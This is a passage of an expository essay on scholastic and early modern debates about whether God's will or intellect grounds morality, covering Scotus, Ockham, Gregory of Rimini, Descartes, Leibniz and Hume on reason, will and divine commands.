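Scotus argues for the neutral first step by supposing that God's intellect already knew, before God willed anything, that there had to be a law against killing. Then either God's will had to agree, and God did not make the law freely, or it could have disagreed, and God could have willed wrongly. Scotus rejects both possibilities and concludes that God's intellect had no such truth to know. An intellectualist who thinks of freedom as complete rationality would accept that God's will had to agree and deny that this is a defect.

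In the encyclopedia entry, Williams compares God's choice of laws to God's choice of creatures. There are elephants and no unicorns because God willed it so. In the same way, people have a duty to honour their parents but not their cousins, because God willed the one duty and not the other. God may have had some reasons for this, but none that fully explains it, because a full explanation apart from God's will would make the law necessary.

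Aquinas thought that God could choose among many wise worlds, but that once God had decided to make human beings, their nature determined the basic moral law for them. Scotus thought that even then God had a choice about the law.

### Absolute and ordained power

God could therefore have made other laws, and might still change the present ones. Theologians distinguished between God's absolute power, what he could do without contradiction, and his ordained power, what he does within the order he has established. In Distinction 44 of the first book of the *Ordinatio*, Scotus applies this distinction to anyone who acts by intellect and will and can either follow a law or depart from it. He compares it to the lawyers' distinction between what people can do in fact (*de facto*) and what they can do by right (*de jure*).

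Scotus compares God's power over contingent laws to a king's power over laws he has made. A subject who breaks the king's law acts wrongly because he can't change it, but the king can establish a new law that makes his own act lawful. God can use his absolute power to act outside the present order, but whatever he did would belong to another order that was just as right, so he would not be acting wrongly.

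Earlier theologians mostly used the phrase "absolute power" for what God could have done before settling on any order. Scotus's comparison with a king makes it sound more like a power to intervene in the order that already exists, as God seems to do with Abraham.

Scotus also distinguishes general laws from particular judgements. "Every murderer shall die" is a law, while "this murderer shall die" is a judgement that applies it. God has established a law that whoever dies in sin will be damned. Someone who will in fact die in sin could still be saved under this law, because God could give him grace before he dies. Scotus compares this to a king who prevents a man from committing murder and so breaks no law by not executing him. Judas, however, is already damned, so God could save him only by absolute power.

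The same passage contains Scotus's strongest statement about law and will, that "no law is right save as it is established by the divine will". Taken alone, this would make even the ban on hating God depend on God's will, which contradicts Distinction 37. It makes more sense if Scotus means only laws whose opposites are possible, like his own example, the rule that God gives people grace before he brings them to glory. A note inserted in the text supports this reading, because it explains that no necessity arises from the terms of such laws. But the note also offers a milder alternative, that God's wisdom establishes them.

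### What God owes to creatures

Scotus still has to explain how God can be just if God may suspend the rules of justice between people. He discusses this in Distinction 46 of the fourth book of the *Ordinatio*, starting from Anselm's definition of justice as rightness of will kept for its own sake. God's justice, Scotus says, inclines God's will in a fixed way towards only one thing, God's own goodness. There is also a kind of justice in giving creatures what suits them, such as heat to fire and cold to water. But Scotus thinks God can act beyond this second kind of justice, and Cross quotes his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

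1. God can will anything that does not involve a contradiction.
2. God cannot will anything that he cannot rightly will, because his will is the first rule.
3. Therefore God can rightly will anything that does not involve a contradiction.

The conclusion follows, but the premises assume much of what is in dispute. Anselm would accept the second premise but reject the first, because he denied that God could will to lie, even though "someone lies" is not a contradiction. Scotus can defend the first premise only by saying that God's nature requires God to love himself but does not determine how God treats creatures.

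Aquinas comes close to this when he says that God is not a debtor to creatures, but he adds that God gives each thing what its nature requires, such as two hands to a human being. Cross reads him as holding that God has no duty to creatures but necessarily treats them as a just ruler would. Scotus denies both the duty and the necessity.

### Wolter and Williams

Modern scholars disagree about whether this makes God's commands arbitrary. Allan Wolter, a Franciscan who translated Scotus's writings on ethics, thought it did not. He took the claim about consonance in Distinction 37 to be about human nature, so that the commandments about other people describe what makes human lives go well. On this reading, God may suspend one of them when keeping it would do more harm than good, but could not suspend them all at once. That would mean creating human beings with one nature and giving them laws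 that suited another, contrary to what God "owes to human nature in virtue of his generosity". Wolter took that phrase from Scotus's discussion of God's justice.

Scotus's treatment of polygamy in the time of Abraham also supports Wolter, since it gives God a reason of the kind Wolter describes. Scotus says that God "reasonably" allowed a man to have several wives then, because few people worshipped God and those who did needed many children to carry on the faith.

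Williams thinks Wolter and others have tried to rescue Scotus from a view they find embarrassing. On his reading, the goodness of almost all things and the rightness of almost all acts depend wholly on God's will, and nothing in God's intellect or in human nature explains what God wills about them. He relies on Scotus's claim in Distinction 37 that the commandments about other people are contingent, and on passages where Scotus says contingent laws are right only because God accepts them. He agrees that God acts according to right reason, but takes this to mean only that God chooses ends before means. In an older version of the encyclopedia entry, which Peped's *Duns Scotus* reproduces, Williams wrote that he believed Scotus was some sort of divine-command theorist. In the current version, he presents this only as a supposition.

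Mary Beth Ingham, who shares Wolter's general approach, replied to Williams in *Letting Scotus Speak for Himself* (2001). She takes his reading to imply that people could not know moral truths by natural reason alone and would need supernatural revelation. That would be a serious problem, because Scotus says that virtues come from repeated acts that agree with right reason. Williams has continued to defend his reading. He lists among his articles a 2009 reply to Ingham and a 2022 paper on intuitionism and natural law.

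Gordon, in *‘All is foreseen, and freedom of choice is granted’*, tries to reconcile Wolter and Williams by arguing that human freedom is a barrier to God's using his power arbitrarily. The argument depends on the view that the future is not yet settled, even for God's foreknowledge. It also does little to explain the command to kill Isaac, which came from God and not from a human choice.

Neither Wolter nor Williams can explain all the texts. Wolter's account fits polygamy much better than it fits Isaac, because Scotus names no harm that sparing Isaac would have done. The words about generosity are also weaker evidence than Wolter needs, since a generous gift is usually one that the giver didn't have to make. Williams's account has trouble with consonance. According to Cross, Williams thinks the commandments about other people are consonant with natural law simply because God wills them.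 But in Scotus's own example, private property suits a peaceful community because of what people are like, not because anyone wills it.

### Contingent laws and laws with exceptions

Borland and Hillman (2017), in *Scotus and God's Arbitrary Will*, argue that scholars have confused Scotus's claim that the commandments concerning other people are contingent with his claim that they are not universal. A country's rule about driving on the left, for example, is contingent because the country could have chosen the right, but it may still apply to every driver there. The rule about returning property has exceptions, such as Aquinas's weapon, but nobody had to decide that it should. The order to kill Isaac shows at most that the ban on killing has an exception, not that God could have made a world in which murder was generally right.

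Borland's earlier dissertation, *The ethics and voluntarism of John Duns Scotus*, instead places the contingency in God's free choice of which natures to create. On this reading, once God has chosen, his goodness constrains him to intend what would be good for the creatures that have those natures. This may bring Scotus too close to Aquinas, because Scotus says that God's justice inclines him in a fixed way only towards his own goodness, and a constraint to intend the good of creatures looks like a second fixed inclination.

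Thomas Ward (2019) goes further and argues that for Scotus all natural laws hold because of the natures of actual things. God's commands usually match these laws but don't create them. People therefore have real moral reasons that are not absolutely binding, because God can command or permit something else. On this reading, Abraham had a moral reason not to kill his son, which God's command outweighed but did not remove. This fits the story better than the idea that killing Isaac simply became right, because it explains why the order was such a severe test. Ward's reading is harder to reconcile with Scotus's statement that no law is right unless God's will establishes it. Ward could answer that Scotus means only what finally binds people, not every moral reason they have.

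### Beauty as a reason

Cross proposes a reading between Wolter's and Williams's, though nearer to Williams's. On his reading, God has aesthetic rather than moral reasons for the commandments about other people. God sees that a certain law fits well with the duty to love God and with the creatures it governs, much as a mathematician sees that a proof is elegant. According to the summary on Moral Apologetics, John Hare similarly takes Scotus to mean that the commandments fit human nature harmoniously or beautifully but do not follow from it.

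Part of Cross's evidence is Scotus's vocabulary. Scotus uses "consonance" for the relation between laws, and elsewhere uses the related idea of fittingness for the relation between a good act and the nature of the person who does it. He also takes perceptions of fit very seriously, arguing that if the idea of an infinite being contained a contradiction, the intellect would notice it as easily as the ear notices a discord. Fit can therefore be a strong reason without being a logical requirement. Several incompatible laws might each fit well, as several different chords might each complete a piece of music, and God could choose any of them. Cross suggests that the simple obedience involved in Abraham's case may have appealed to God.

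The historian of ethics Terence Irwin objects to this kind of reading. He argues that if reason can discover which laws fit best, God's intellect must know this before God's will chooses, so God would find the right exceptions rather than freely make them. Cross answers that knowing which law fits best doesn't oblige God to choose it, and that God might choose a less beautiful one. This protects God's freedom but makes beauty a weak constraint. Cross admits that Scotus gives no clear example of a command too lacking in beauty for God to issue.

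Another question is why Abraham had to obey. God's finding a law beautiful doesn't by itself oblige anyone to follow it. Cross finds no passage in which Scotus derives the duty to obey God from the duty to love God, which would be the obvious answer. Cross suggests, though he calls the idea speculative, that for Scotus laws bind people through the threat of punishment. Scotus does say that rulers' laws can compel people "with threats and terror", and he describes God as a judge who avenges sin. But this explanation fits badly with Scotus's account of the affection for justice, by which a free will can do what is right for its own sake. If Abraham obeyed only because he feared punishment, he acted from the affection for advantage and so was no more just than Anselm's half-made angel.

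## Can God command hatred of God?

Scotus thought that not even God could make it right to hate God. Ockham disagreed. Kilcullen, in *Ockham's Philosophical Theology*, cites a passage from Ockham's 1317–18 lectures on the *Sentences* which holds that hating God could be a right act if God commanded it. If so, it is hard to see what could be right or wrong before God wills anything, and the answer to question (a) seems to be simply no.

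### What the word "theft" signifies

Ockham's argument begins with the meaning of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham* explains that, for him, some words apply to one thing and also bring another to mind. "Brave" applies to brave people and brings to mind their bravery. Ockham treats "theft", "adultery" and "hatred" the same way. "Theft" applies to an act, such as taking a purse, and also conveys that the person doing it is obligated not to do it.

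In the fifteenth question on the second book of the *Sentences*, he uses this to separate the act from its wrongness. With two premises that he states elsewhere, the argument runs:

1. To do evil is to do something while under an obligation to do the opposite.
2. God is under no obligation.
3. Whatever God brings about through creatures, he could bring about by himself.
4. So God could cause the act that we call theft or hatred, and would do no evil.
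5. A creature does evil in such an act only because God has commanded the opposite.
6. So if God commanded the act, a creature who did it would act well, and could even earn merit.

Ockham adds that people would then no longer call it theft or hatred, because those words imply an obligation that no longer exists.

Kwasniewski finds this renaming absurd, and objects that for Aquinas theft is wrong whatever anyone calls it. But Aquinas also denied that the Israelites stole the Egyptians' gold, since God had given it to them. The real difference is that for Aquinas God's command changes the obligation by changing who owns the gold, while for Ockham it can change the obligation directly.

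Hatred of God is a harder case than theft. Ockham holds that only acts of will, not outward acts, are good or bad in themselves. Someone who takes gold at God's command can do so with a good intention. But hatred is itself an act of will, so there is no separate outward act that could take its moral value from a better intention.

The scholastics generally accepted that God has no obligations in the strict sense, so the argument depends mostly on its first premise, that evil is only the breach of an obligation. Anselm and Aquinas would reject this premise, because they thought an act could be unfitting or contrary to wisdom even if nobody was obliged to avoid it. If the premise is true, Ockham can easily explain why God never sins, which Scotus found difficult. God cannot sin because, unlike creatures, he has no obligations to breach. But we can't infer from this what God will or won't do.

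Ockham is describing God's absolute power, and he doesn't suggest that God plans to command hatred. He also rejects the idea that God has two powers, one orderly and one not. In his view, God always acts in accordance with what God has ordained.

Ockham returns to the claim about hatred in the fourth book, where he argues that even a person who sees God in heaven could reject him. He says that every will can conform to a command from God. God can command a created will to hate him, so a created will can do it. And if the act could be right on earth, it could also be right in heaven.

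### A command that love cannot obey

Ockham returned to the problem in his *Quodlibets*, which grew out of disputations held in London in 1322–24. In the fourteenth question of the third set, he argues that loving God above all things is always virtuous. He then considers the objection that God could order someone to study so intently that for a time she did not think of God, and so did not love him. If she loved God anyway, the objection goes, she would be disobeying, and her love would not be virtuous.

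Ockham answers with a definition. To love God above all things is "to love whatever God wills to be loved", and he takes this to include obeying God's commands. Suppose, then, that God commands Marie not to love him this afternoon:

1. Whoever loves God above all things does what God commands.
2. God commands Marie not to love him this afternoon.
3. Suppose that she loves God above all things this afternoon.
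4. Then, by 1 and 2, she does not love God this afternoon.
5. This contradicts 3, so she cannot love God above all things this afternoon.

Ockham says that the command seems to involve no contradiction, and he does not rule out that God could give it. He concludes that while the command is in force, Marie's will cannot produce this kind of love, although she could still feel a simpler, natural affection for God. The love that he calls always virtuous never becomes a sin, because it would be impossible in the one situation where God had forbidden it.

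Kwasniewski describes a similar difficulty about hatred. If Marie hated God because God told her to, she would be obeying him, and since obedience to God is an act of love, she would not be hating him. This follows only if she obeys out of love. She might instead obey out of fear of punishment, or become absorbed in her work and forget about God altogether. She would then fulfill the command without contradiction, but not from the motive that Ockham thinks makes an act perfectly virtuous.

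The derivation also depends on a rather legal idea of love, in which loving God requires obeying him. A child who keeps loving his mother after she says "stop loving me" doesn't show a lack of love. If love for God is more like the child's, then Marie can love God and disobey him, and the contradiction disappears. Ockham would then have to say either that her love was wrong or that God could not forbid it.

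Clark (1973), in *The Structure of Ockham's Moral Doctrine*, thinks that Ockham changed his mind about commands to hate God. The texts fit this, since the boldest statements are in the earlier lectures. The lectures on the second and fourth books also survive only in a listener's transcript, which Ockham never revised. But in his later argument Ockham does not withdraw the premise that evil is the breach of an obligation, and shows only that love of God is a special case.

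### Right reason without revelation

In another of the *Quodlibets*, Ockham asks whether morality can be a demonstrative science, one that proves its conclusions from evident premises. He answers that part of it can, so he doesn't hold that people learn right and wrong only from God's commands.

What Ockham calls positive moral science consists of human and divine laws about acts that are good or bad "only because they are prohibited or commanded by a superior", in Clark's translation. Lawyers argue from these laws, but their conclusions are not proofs, because the laws are not evident. Non-positive moral science directs people without anyone's command. It starts from principles that are self-evident or learned from experience, such as that the will ought to conform to right reason. Kilcullen collects further examples from Ockham's other works, including the duties to repay a benefactor and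 to help anyone who would otherwise die of need. Ockham thinks non-positive moral science is more certain than many other sciences, because people have surer experience of their own acts than of other people's.

Someone who has never heard of the Bible can therefore judge correctly. For example, a merchant who finds a stranger starving by the road can see that she ought to feed him without knowing that God commands it. Braekman, in *Ockham et la possibilité de vouloir le mal sub ratione mali* ("Ockham and the Possibility of Willing Evil as Evil"), describes reason and revelation as two ways in which God lets people know his will.

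The merchant can also act well when she is mistaken. Suppose the stranger is a fraud with a full purse, but she has taken reasonable care to check and believes he is starving. Ockham says her will is right if she helps him. If she refused while believing he was starving, she would sin, because God wants people to follow their reason when its errors are not their fault. If she was careless about the facts, her ignorance is her own fault and doesn't excuse her.

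In an early work on the virtues, Ockham describes five stages of moral virtue. At the first, a person wants to do what right reason requires. At the second, she would do it even if it meant her death, and at the third, she does it only because reason requires it. At the fourth, she does it for the love of God, and the fifth adds a heroism beyond what the second demands. A person can go directly from the third stage to the fifth, without acting for the love of God. According to Kilcullen, Ockham also thinks that even pagans can love God above all things, since they can know by natural reason that they should. None of this is enough for salvation, which depends on God's grace.

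### Wanting evil as evil

People use right reason to judge what they should do, but Ockham thinks this judgment never compels them to do it. He defines freedom as the power to cause or not cause the same effect while everything outside that power stays the same. He thinks experience makes it evident that people have this power, though no one can prove it. However firmly a person concludes by reason that she should do something, she finds that she can want to do it, not want to do it, or positively reject it.

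Ockham shares most of this with Scotus, but they disagree about timing. Scotus holds that Marie can refuse the job at the very moment she accepts it. According to Kilcullen, Ockham thinks the power to do the opposite requires some time to pass. Marie accepts now, and a moment later she can refuse, even if nothing else in the universe has changed.

In another respect, Ockham gives the will more freedom than Scotus did. He thinks people can reject perfect happiness, which Scotus doubted, and can reject God even when they see him directly. He accepts that people naturally tend towards their own ultimate good, but argues that they would deserve no praise for pursuing it if they could not help doing so. He also argues that nobody could sin deliberately if people could not knowingly act against that good.

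Ockham also thinks that people can want evil as evil. This seems to contradict the guise of the good, which says that whatever people want appears good to them in some way. In the eighth of his *Quaestiones variae* ("Various Questions"), the text on which Braekman concentrates, Ockham separates two meanings of "good". It can mean whatever someone wants or could want, or it can mean what is honourable, useful or pleasant. In the first sense, people want only what is good, but this is as trivial as saying that the eye sees only what is visible. In the second sense, Ockham says, people can want something evil that neither is good nor appears to be.

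Ockham's example is the worship of foreign gods. Suppose Marie's intellect correctly judges that such worship is evil. If she can still want it, she can want an evil that she recognises as evil. If she can't, she can never sin by choosing it, because the sin would consist in wanting what right reason forbids. But then she earns no merit by refusing it either. Ockham thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that she can want it.

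This is a good argument that people can knowingly do wrong, but it doesn't refute the guise of the good. Marie might know the worship is wrong but want to join in because she enjoys the festivals. The worship would then appear good to her in one way, as the cake does to the dieter, and she could still sin by joining in or earn merit by staying away. Braekman says Ockham accepts that a sinner may find the act pleasant, and takes "good" in this argument to mean morally honourable. On that reading, Ockham rejects intellectualism but not the guise of the good.

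His wording suggests a stronger claim. His list of goods also includes the useful and the pleasant, so Marie could apparently want to worship foreign gods while expecting it to be neither useful nor pleasant. The argument from merit doesn't require this claim, though he may well have believed it, and it fits his view that people can reject their own happiness.

It is uncertain whether Scotus had already said the same. Braekman reports that Hoffmann takes Scotus to deny that anyone can want evil under the aspect of evil. Guido Alliney thinks Scotus held that people can choose an evil without any good aspect to justify it, but cannot choose it because it is evil. Braekman presents Ockham as taking the step his predecessors had not dared to take. Ockham also thinks that people who sin from malice know what they are doing more fully than those who sin from ignorance. This conflicts with the Paris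 masters' view that malice always involves some error or ignorance.

### Divine commands or right reason?

John Lutterell, a Thomist and former chancellor of Oxford, accused Ockham of heresy in fifty-six propositions. Kwasniewski says Lutterell brought Ockham before the papal court at Avignon in 1324, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is unclear who took the accusation there. The suspect claims were largely about the Eucharist, not ethics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*. A commission of theologians made some stern pronouncements, but the papacy never officially condemned Ockham's views. Ockham fled in 1328 because of a different dispute. He had concluded that Pope John XXII was a heretic for rejecting the Franciscan view of poverty.

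Scholars still disagree about what kind of moral theory Ockham held. One reason, according to Peter King's *Ockham's Ethical Theory* (2006), is that Ockham never set it out systematically, only in scattered remarks. In 1973 Clark wrote that most scholars read Ockham as a voluntarist about morality. A minority, mainly readers of his later political works, saw him as a defender of unchanging natural law. But the difference between his academic and political writings can't fully explain the dispute, because the academic writings alone contain both an ethics of divine commands and a demonstrative science of morals, as A. S. McGrade points out in *Natural Law and Moral Omnipotence* (2006).

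Thomas Osborne defends the majority reading in *Ockham as a divine-command theorist* (2005). He argues that for Ockham a divine command ultimately makes a moral judgement true, and that God could give a different moral value even to loving God. Osborne accepts that people without revelation can judge correctly. Using right reason, they reliably judge that they should do what God has in fact commanded, but their reasoning does not make the judgement true.

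Marilyn McCord Adams gives right reason more authority. She treats it as a moral standard in its own right, and holds that God's commands bind people because, according to right reason, God deserves to be loved above all things and obeyed. Kilcullen takes a similar view, and notes that being able to override rules is not the same as being their source. For example, a court can cancel a contract, but people's duty to keep their contracts doesn't come only from court orders.

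Two considerations favour Adams. First, Ockham says that positive moral science deals with acts that are good or bad *only* because a superior has commanded or forbidden them. This would be an odd way to distinguish one part of morality if all of morality were like that. Second, a command to obey God can't explain why people should obey God, because they would need a reason to obey that command too. Ockham calls it self-evident that nobody should act against God's precept, so this duty, at least, seems not to come from a command.

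Kwasniewski thinks this still leaves Ockham a voluntarist, because God is the cause of everything in creation, not just one superior among others. If God could have made creation otherwise, right reason is right only because God has willed that people follow it. Osborne's reading also explains the exceptions more easily. Ockham treats it as self-evident that one should not kill a person who has done no harm, yet God's command can override this. Anyone who appeals to right reason must then explain why the duty to obey God outweighs other duties that are just as evident. Kilcullen raises this question in a note but doesn't answer it.

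A natural reason to obey God is that he is the highest good, and so has the strongest claim on anyone's love. Abraham could obey the command to sacrifice his son on these grounds, because he loved God more than his son, but this doesn't work for a command to hate God. On Adams's reading, the reason to obey that command would be that God deserves to be loved above all things, which is also the best reason not to hate him. On Osborne's reading there is no such conflict, because loving God has no moral value that God could not change.

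### Andrew of Neufchateau and Gregory of Rimini

On either reading, Ockham thought that God's intellect and will are in no way distinct, and that "intellect" and "will" are different terms for one simple being. He therefore did not place God's will above God's intellect, and he rejected Scotus's description of God's lawmaking as a sequence of steps.

Andrew of Neufchateau, a Franciscan who lectured in Paris around 1358–59, did put the will first. Idziak (2021), in *God's Will as the Foundation of Morality*, translates his thesis that every good act of a rational creature is good because God's will freely decrees it, not because it is good by nature or because God's intellect has already judged it good. Andrew applies this principle to everything God does outside himself, so he answers no to both (a) and (b).

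He borrowed several of his arguments from the English theologian Thomas Bradwardine. If God's intellect judged first, he says, either God's will would have to follow the judgement, and God would not be free, or it could go against the judgement, and God could act against reason. Scotus had argued similarly about God's laws, and an intellectualist can again reply that following reason does not make God less free.

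Andrew also gives a human example. Someone has the power to pardon one of two condemned prisoners who don't differ in any relevant way. She can't determine by reason which to choose, yet she acts justly whichever one she pardons. Andrew infers that a choice can be just without being determined by reason, and that the same must be true of God's choices.

He needs the example to show that a will can make an option good, but like Aquinas's identical stones, it shows only that a will can choose between equally good options. She decides which prisoner goes free, but her choice doesn't make pardoning either of them just. That depends on facts she didn't choose, such as her authority to pardon and the equal claims of the two men. If one prisoner were innocent and the other a murderer, pardoning the murderer would not become just because she preferred it.

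Later voluntarists at Paris moved away from Andrew's position. Pierre d'Ailly, who lectured there in 1377, held that God's will and intellect are identical in every way. He still preferred to say that God's will is the law, but only because of how we use the words. God knows about sins but does not will them, so "God knows it" doesn't imply that an act is obligatory, while "God wills it to be obligatory" does. D'Ailly's student Jean Gerson said that neither will nor reason comes first in God and that obligation requires both.

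Gregory of Rimini, an Augustinian friar who lectured at Paris in the 1340s, had already rejected the idea that sin depends on a command. He held that to sin is to act against right reason. Even if the impossible were true and God did not exist or God's reason was mistaken, he says, someone who acted against the right reason of an angel or a human being would still sin. And even if there were no right reason anywhere, it would still be a sin to do what right reason would forbid if it existed.

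Anselm had used an impossible supposition in a similar way when he denied that lying would be right if God willed to lie. Gregory uses his to find out what makes an act a sin, by supposing in turn that God and right reason do not exist. Without God there would be no commands, and without right reason no one would judge correctly. If the act would still be a sin, its wrongness must lie in something that a correct judgement would recognise but not create.

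An opponent can deny that anything would be a sin in such a world, and Gregory's supposition doesn't prove otherwise. But Gregory also distinguished between an indicative law, which tells people that an act is good or bad, and an imperative law, which orders them to do it or avoid it. God could issue an imperative to hate him, but for Gregory, no order could change the fact that God deserves love. For Ockham, however, if evil is only the breach of an obligation, the fact that God deserves love would not by itself make hating him wrong.

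## From the scholastics to Hume

Ockham thought that God could change what is right, but like most scholastics he held that not even God could make a contradiction true. René Descartes (1596–1650), who had studied scholastic philosophy at a Jesuit school, rejected even that limit on God's power. Leibniz attacked Descartes's view, and half a century later David Hume separated reason from desire without bringing God into the argument. The work of these three writers is a good test of whether the medieval dispute influenced modern views of reason and desire or only resembles them.

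### Descartes on created truths

Descartes announced his view in 1630, in three letters to Marin Mersenne, a friar in Paris. In the first, translated in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013), he writes that God laid down the truths of mathematics as a king lays down laws in his kingdom. He says that calling these truths independent of God would treat God like Jupiter, who was subject to the Fates. To the objection that a king can change his laws, he replies that God can change these truths if God's will can change, but that God is as eternal and unchangeable as they are. In the third letter he adds that God was as free to make the radii of a circle unequal as he was to refrain from creating the world.

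Descartes argues that God is the author of everything, that the eternal truths are something, and that God is therefore their author. This doesn't show that they depend on God's will, since they might depend on God's intellect. But Descartes holds that willing, understanding and creating are one thing in God, and that none comes before the others even conceptually. Aquinas had kept a conceptual difference between God's will and intellect, which allowed him to say that wisdom directs the will.

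Scotus had compared God to a king too, but only for contingent laws. If even truths that hold by the meaning of their terms depend on God's will, then so does every law that passes Scotus's test, including the ban on hating God.

Descartes also calls the truths of mathematics necessary, and *Descartes on Modality and the Eternal Truths* points out the apparent conflict. If God could have made one and two add up to something other than three, it is hard to see why they must add up to three. One possible answer is that God willed the necessity along with the truth. Similarly, a bishop in chess must move diagonally, although the people who made the rules could have chosen otherwise. But we can easily imagine a bishop moving differently, while nobody can imagine twice four making anything but eight. Descartes admits this, and says that although we don't understand how God could have made it false,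 we do understand that God could have.

In 1641, Mersenne and other critics challenged Descartes's account of freedom in the sixth set of *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*. Descartes had written that indifference, being drawn no more to one option than to another, is a defect that disappears when a person clearly sees what to do. The critics answered that God has always seen perfectly clearly what to do, yet it is an article of faith that God was indifferent about whether to create a world. So either seeing clearly doesn't remove indifference, or God was not free.

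Descartes replies that God's freedom differs in kind from ours. God was indifferent to everything, because nothing was good or true before God willed it. Creating the world in time, for example, was better than creating it from eternity only because God willed it. Human beings, however, find goodness and truth already settled, so the more clearly they see what is good, the more freely they embrace it. Kaufman suggests in *Infimus gradus libertatis?* (2003) that Descartes thought his doctrine of created truths followed from a proper understanding of God's freedom.

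Descartes therefore denies that moral truth is prior to God's will (a) and that God's knowledge of the good settles what God wills (b). For human beings, he comes close to accepting that an agent's judgement settles its choice (c). He qualified this in a letter of 1645, saying that a person can hold back from a clearly known good, provided he thinks it good to prove his freedom by doing so. Even this person is pursuing something that seems good to him.

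### Leibniz on God and tyrants

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) had once been a voluntarist about eternal truths, as Blank (2006) notes in *Leibniz on Justice as a Common Concept*. By 1686, when he wrote *Discourse on Metaphysics*, he found the view dangerous. In the second section of the *Discourse*, he rejects the claim that God's works are good only because God made them, and the English translation's editors identify this claim as Descartes's position in the Sixth Replies.

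Leibniz begins with Genesis, where God looks at what he has made and finds it good. If being good only meant being God's work, God would have had no need to look. (Descartes had quoted the same words to support the opposite view.) Leibniz then asks why anyone should praise God for what he has done, if he would have deserved equal praise for doing the exact opposite. A ruler whose will takes the place of reason, and for whom justice is whatever pleases the most powerful, is a tyrant. Leibniz concludes that the rules of goodness, like the truths of geometry, come from God's understanding, and that neither God's understanding nor his essence depends on his will.

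Leibniz developed the argument in an unfinished paper from about 1703, *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice*, which opens with Socrates' question from the *Euthyphro*. In Blank's reconstruction, Leibniz starts from the accepted idea that God is just. If voluntarism were true, calling God's act just would add nothing to saying that God did it. Leibniz also imagines two judges, one powerful and one powerless, who give the same verdict on the same act. If justice is what pleases the powerful, only the powerful judge's verdict is just, which is absurd. He thinks "just" must mean the same for God and for human beings, or we would not know what we meant by calling God just.

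Leibniz compares justice to arithmetic and thinks both are the same for God as for us. His arithmetical example is that the differences between successive square numbers are the odd numbers: 4 − 1 = 3, 9 − 4 = 5, 16 − 9 = 7. Anyone can see why by drawing a square of dots and adding a row, a column and a corner.

A voluntarist like Descartes could reply that God does deserve praise, because God decided what would deserve it. But then God deserves praise only because God decreed it, and a tyrant could issue a similar decree about himself. Leibniz has shown that voluntarists can't mean by "God is good" what most worshippers mean by it, though he hasn't shown that the worshippers are right.

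In the second part of the paper, *Sur la notion commune de la justice*, Leibniz asks why anyone should be just. He had read of a man in the East Indies who was running from an elephant when a neighbour beat a drum and stopped the animal. Leibniz holds that the man could fairly have complained if the neighbour had heard his cries and, out of sheer inhumanity, refused to beat the drum. He argues by small steps from the duty not to harm people to duties to prevent harm, relieve it, and finally do good when this is no burden. At each step he asks his readers what they would want in the other person's place.

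This reasoning works between equals, who can hurt or help one another. Leibniz therefore imagines someone immortal, invulnerable and invincible, who has nothing to fear or hope from us, and asks whether such a person would have to treat us well. He says Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) would answer no, and would even give this person an absolute right over us. Leibniz replies that God is in this position and is still supremely just. God's motive can't be peace with us, since we could never make war on him, so it must be perfection.

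That gives God a reason to be just, but it doesn't answer Hobbes for every invincible being. A being that didn't care about perfection would have no such reason, however much it knew. Leibniz's case is closer to the modern worry about superintelligence than the scholastics' discussion of angels, because he considers what a far more powerful being would do to us, while they asked whether such a being could fall.

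Leibniz also thinks God's wisdom picks out a single best world, the one that is "simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena." God gets the greatest variety from the simplest laws, as a good architect gets the finest building from the funds available. Leibniz rejects the view that there is always something more perfect. He adds that if God chose A over B without a reason, the choice would deserve no praise. So Leibniz can't leave even the choice between Aquinas's identical stones to God's will.

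He answers yes to both (a) and (b), which puts him close to Abelard. To avoid Abelard's conclusion, he says the worlds God passed over remain possible in themselves, because they contain no contradiction, although a perfectly wise God would never choose them. He doesn't count this as a loss of freedom, since he thinks the highest freedom is to act perfectly according to reason.

### Hume on reason and passion

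For Leibniz, a reason comes before every act of will. Hume (1711–1776), a Scottish philosopher, argued that reason alone never moves the will at all. The argument is in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, opposes the common belief that virtue means letting reason win its fight with passion. It goes like this:

1. Reason does two things. It works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and it learns from experience what causes what.
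2. Mathematics alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what will pay his debt.
3. Knowledge of causes alone moves nobody either. If we care about neither the cause nor the effect, it makes no difference to us that one leads to the other.
4. So reason alone can't produce an act of will.
5. To stop a passion, reason would have to push the other way, and such a push could produce an act of will if it worked alone.
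6. By step 4, reason has no such push, so it can't oppose a passion.

Hume concludes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Reason can still redirect the passions by correcting the beliefs they depend on. If Marie, the nurse with the job offer, learns that the advertised salary was a misprint, she may stop wanting the post, but her wish for a better income is unchanged.

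Hume supports this with a second argument, that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world and so can't conflict with truth. His anger, he says, no more refers to another object than his being over five feet tall does. A passion is therefore unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief about what exists or which means will work. In his most famous example, someone who would let the whole world be destroyed to avoid a scratch on his finger is not being unreasonable. He also says it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good.

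The second argument is weaker than the first, because anger, unlike height, is usually directed at someone for something. But the first depends on step 1, and Aquinas could reply that this step leaves out the intellect's grasp of what is good, which guides choice. Hume would deny that people have any such power, and he argues in the next book of the *Treatise* that they don't discover moral distinctions by reason. The argument about motives doesn't refute Aquinas unless this later argument succeeds.

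Like Hume, Aquinas started from a desire that nobody acquires by reasoning, the desire for happiness. But he thought this desire was directed at the good in general, which the intellect can understand, while Hume set no such limit on what a person may want.

Hume thinks philosophers believed otherwise because some passions are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. His examples include benevolence, love of life, kindness to children, and "the general appetite to good, and aversion to evil, consider'd merely as such". The last is much like the will as Aquinas describes it, but Hume treats it as one passion among others.

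On (c), Hume agrees with the voluntarists. He says that people often knowingly act against their interest, so the sight of the greatest good doesn't always move them. But he doesn't share their reason, that the will is free to go either way. *Of liberty and necessity* defines the will as only an "internal impression" that we feel when we knowingly begin to move or think, and a feeling of this kind can't overrule anything.

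When a dieter eats the cake he judged it best to leave, Scotus would say that the dieter's will could have refused at that moment. Hume would say that a violent passion beat a calm one, and that which of them wins depends on the person's character and present mood, so two dieters alike in every respect would do the same thing. Godfrey of Fontaines had argued similarly against Henry of Ghent, and Hume also agrees with Godfrey that an undetermined choice would be mere chance. So Hume accepts the voluntarists' claim that people can act against their judgement, but rejects the power of the will that they used to explain it.

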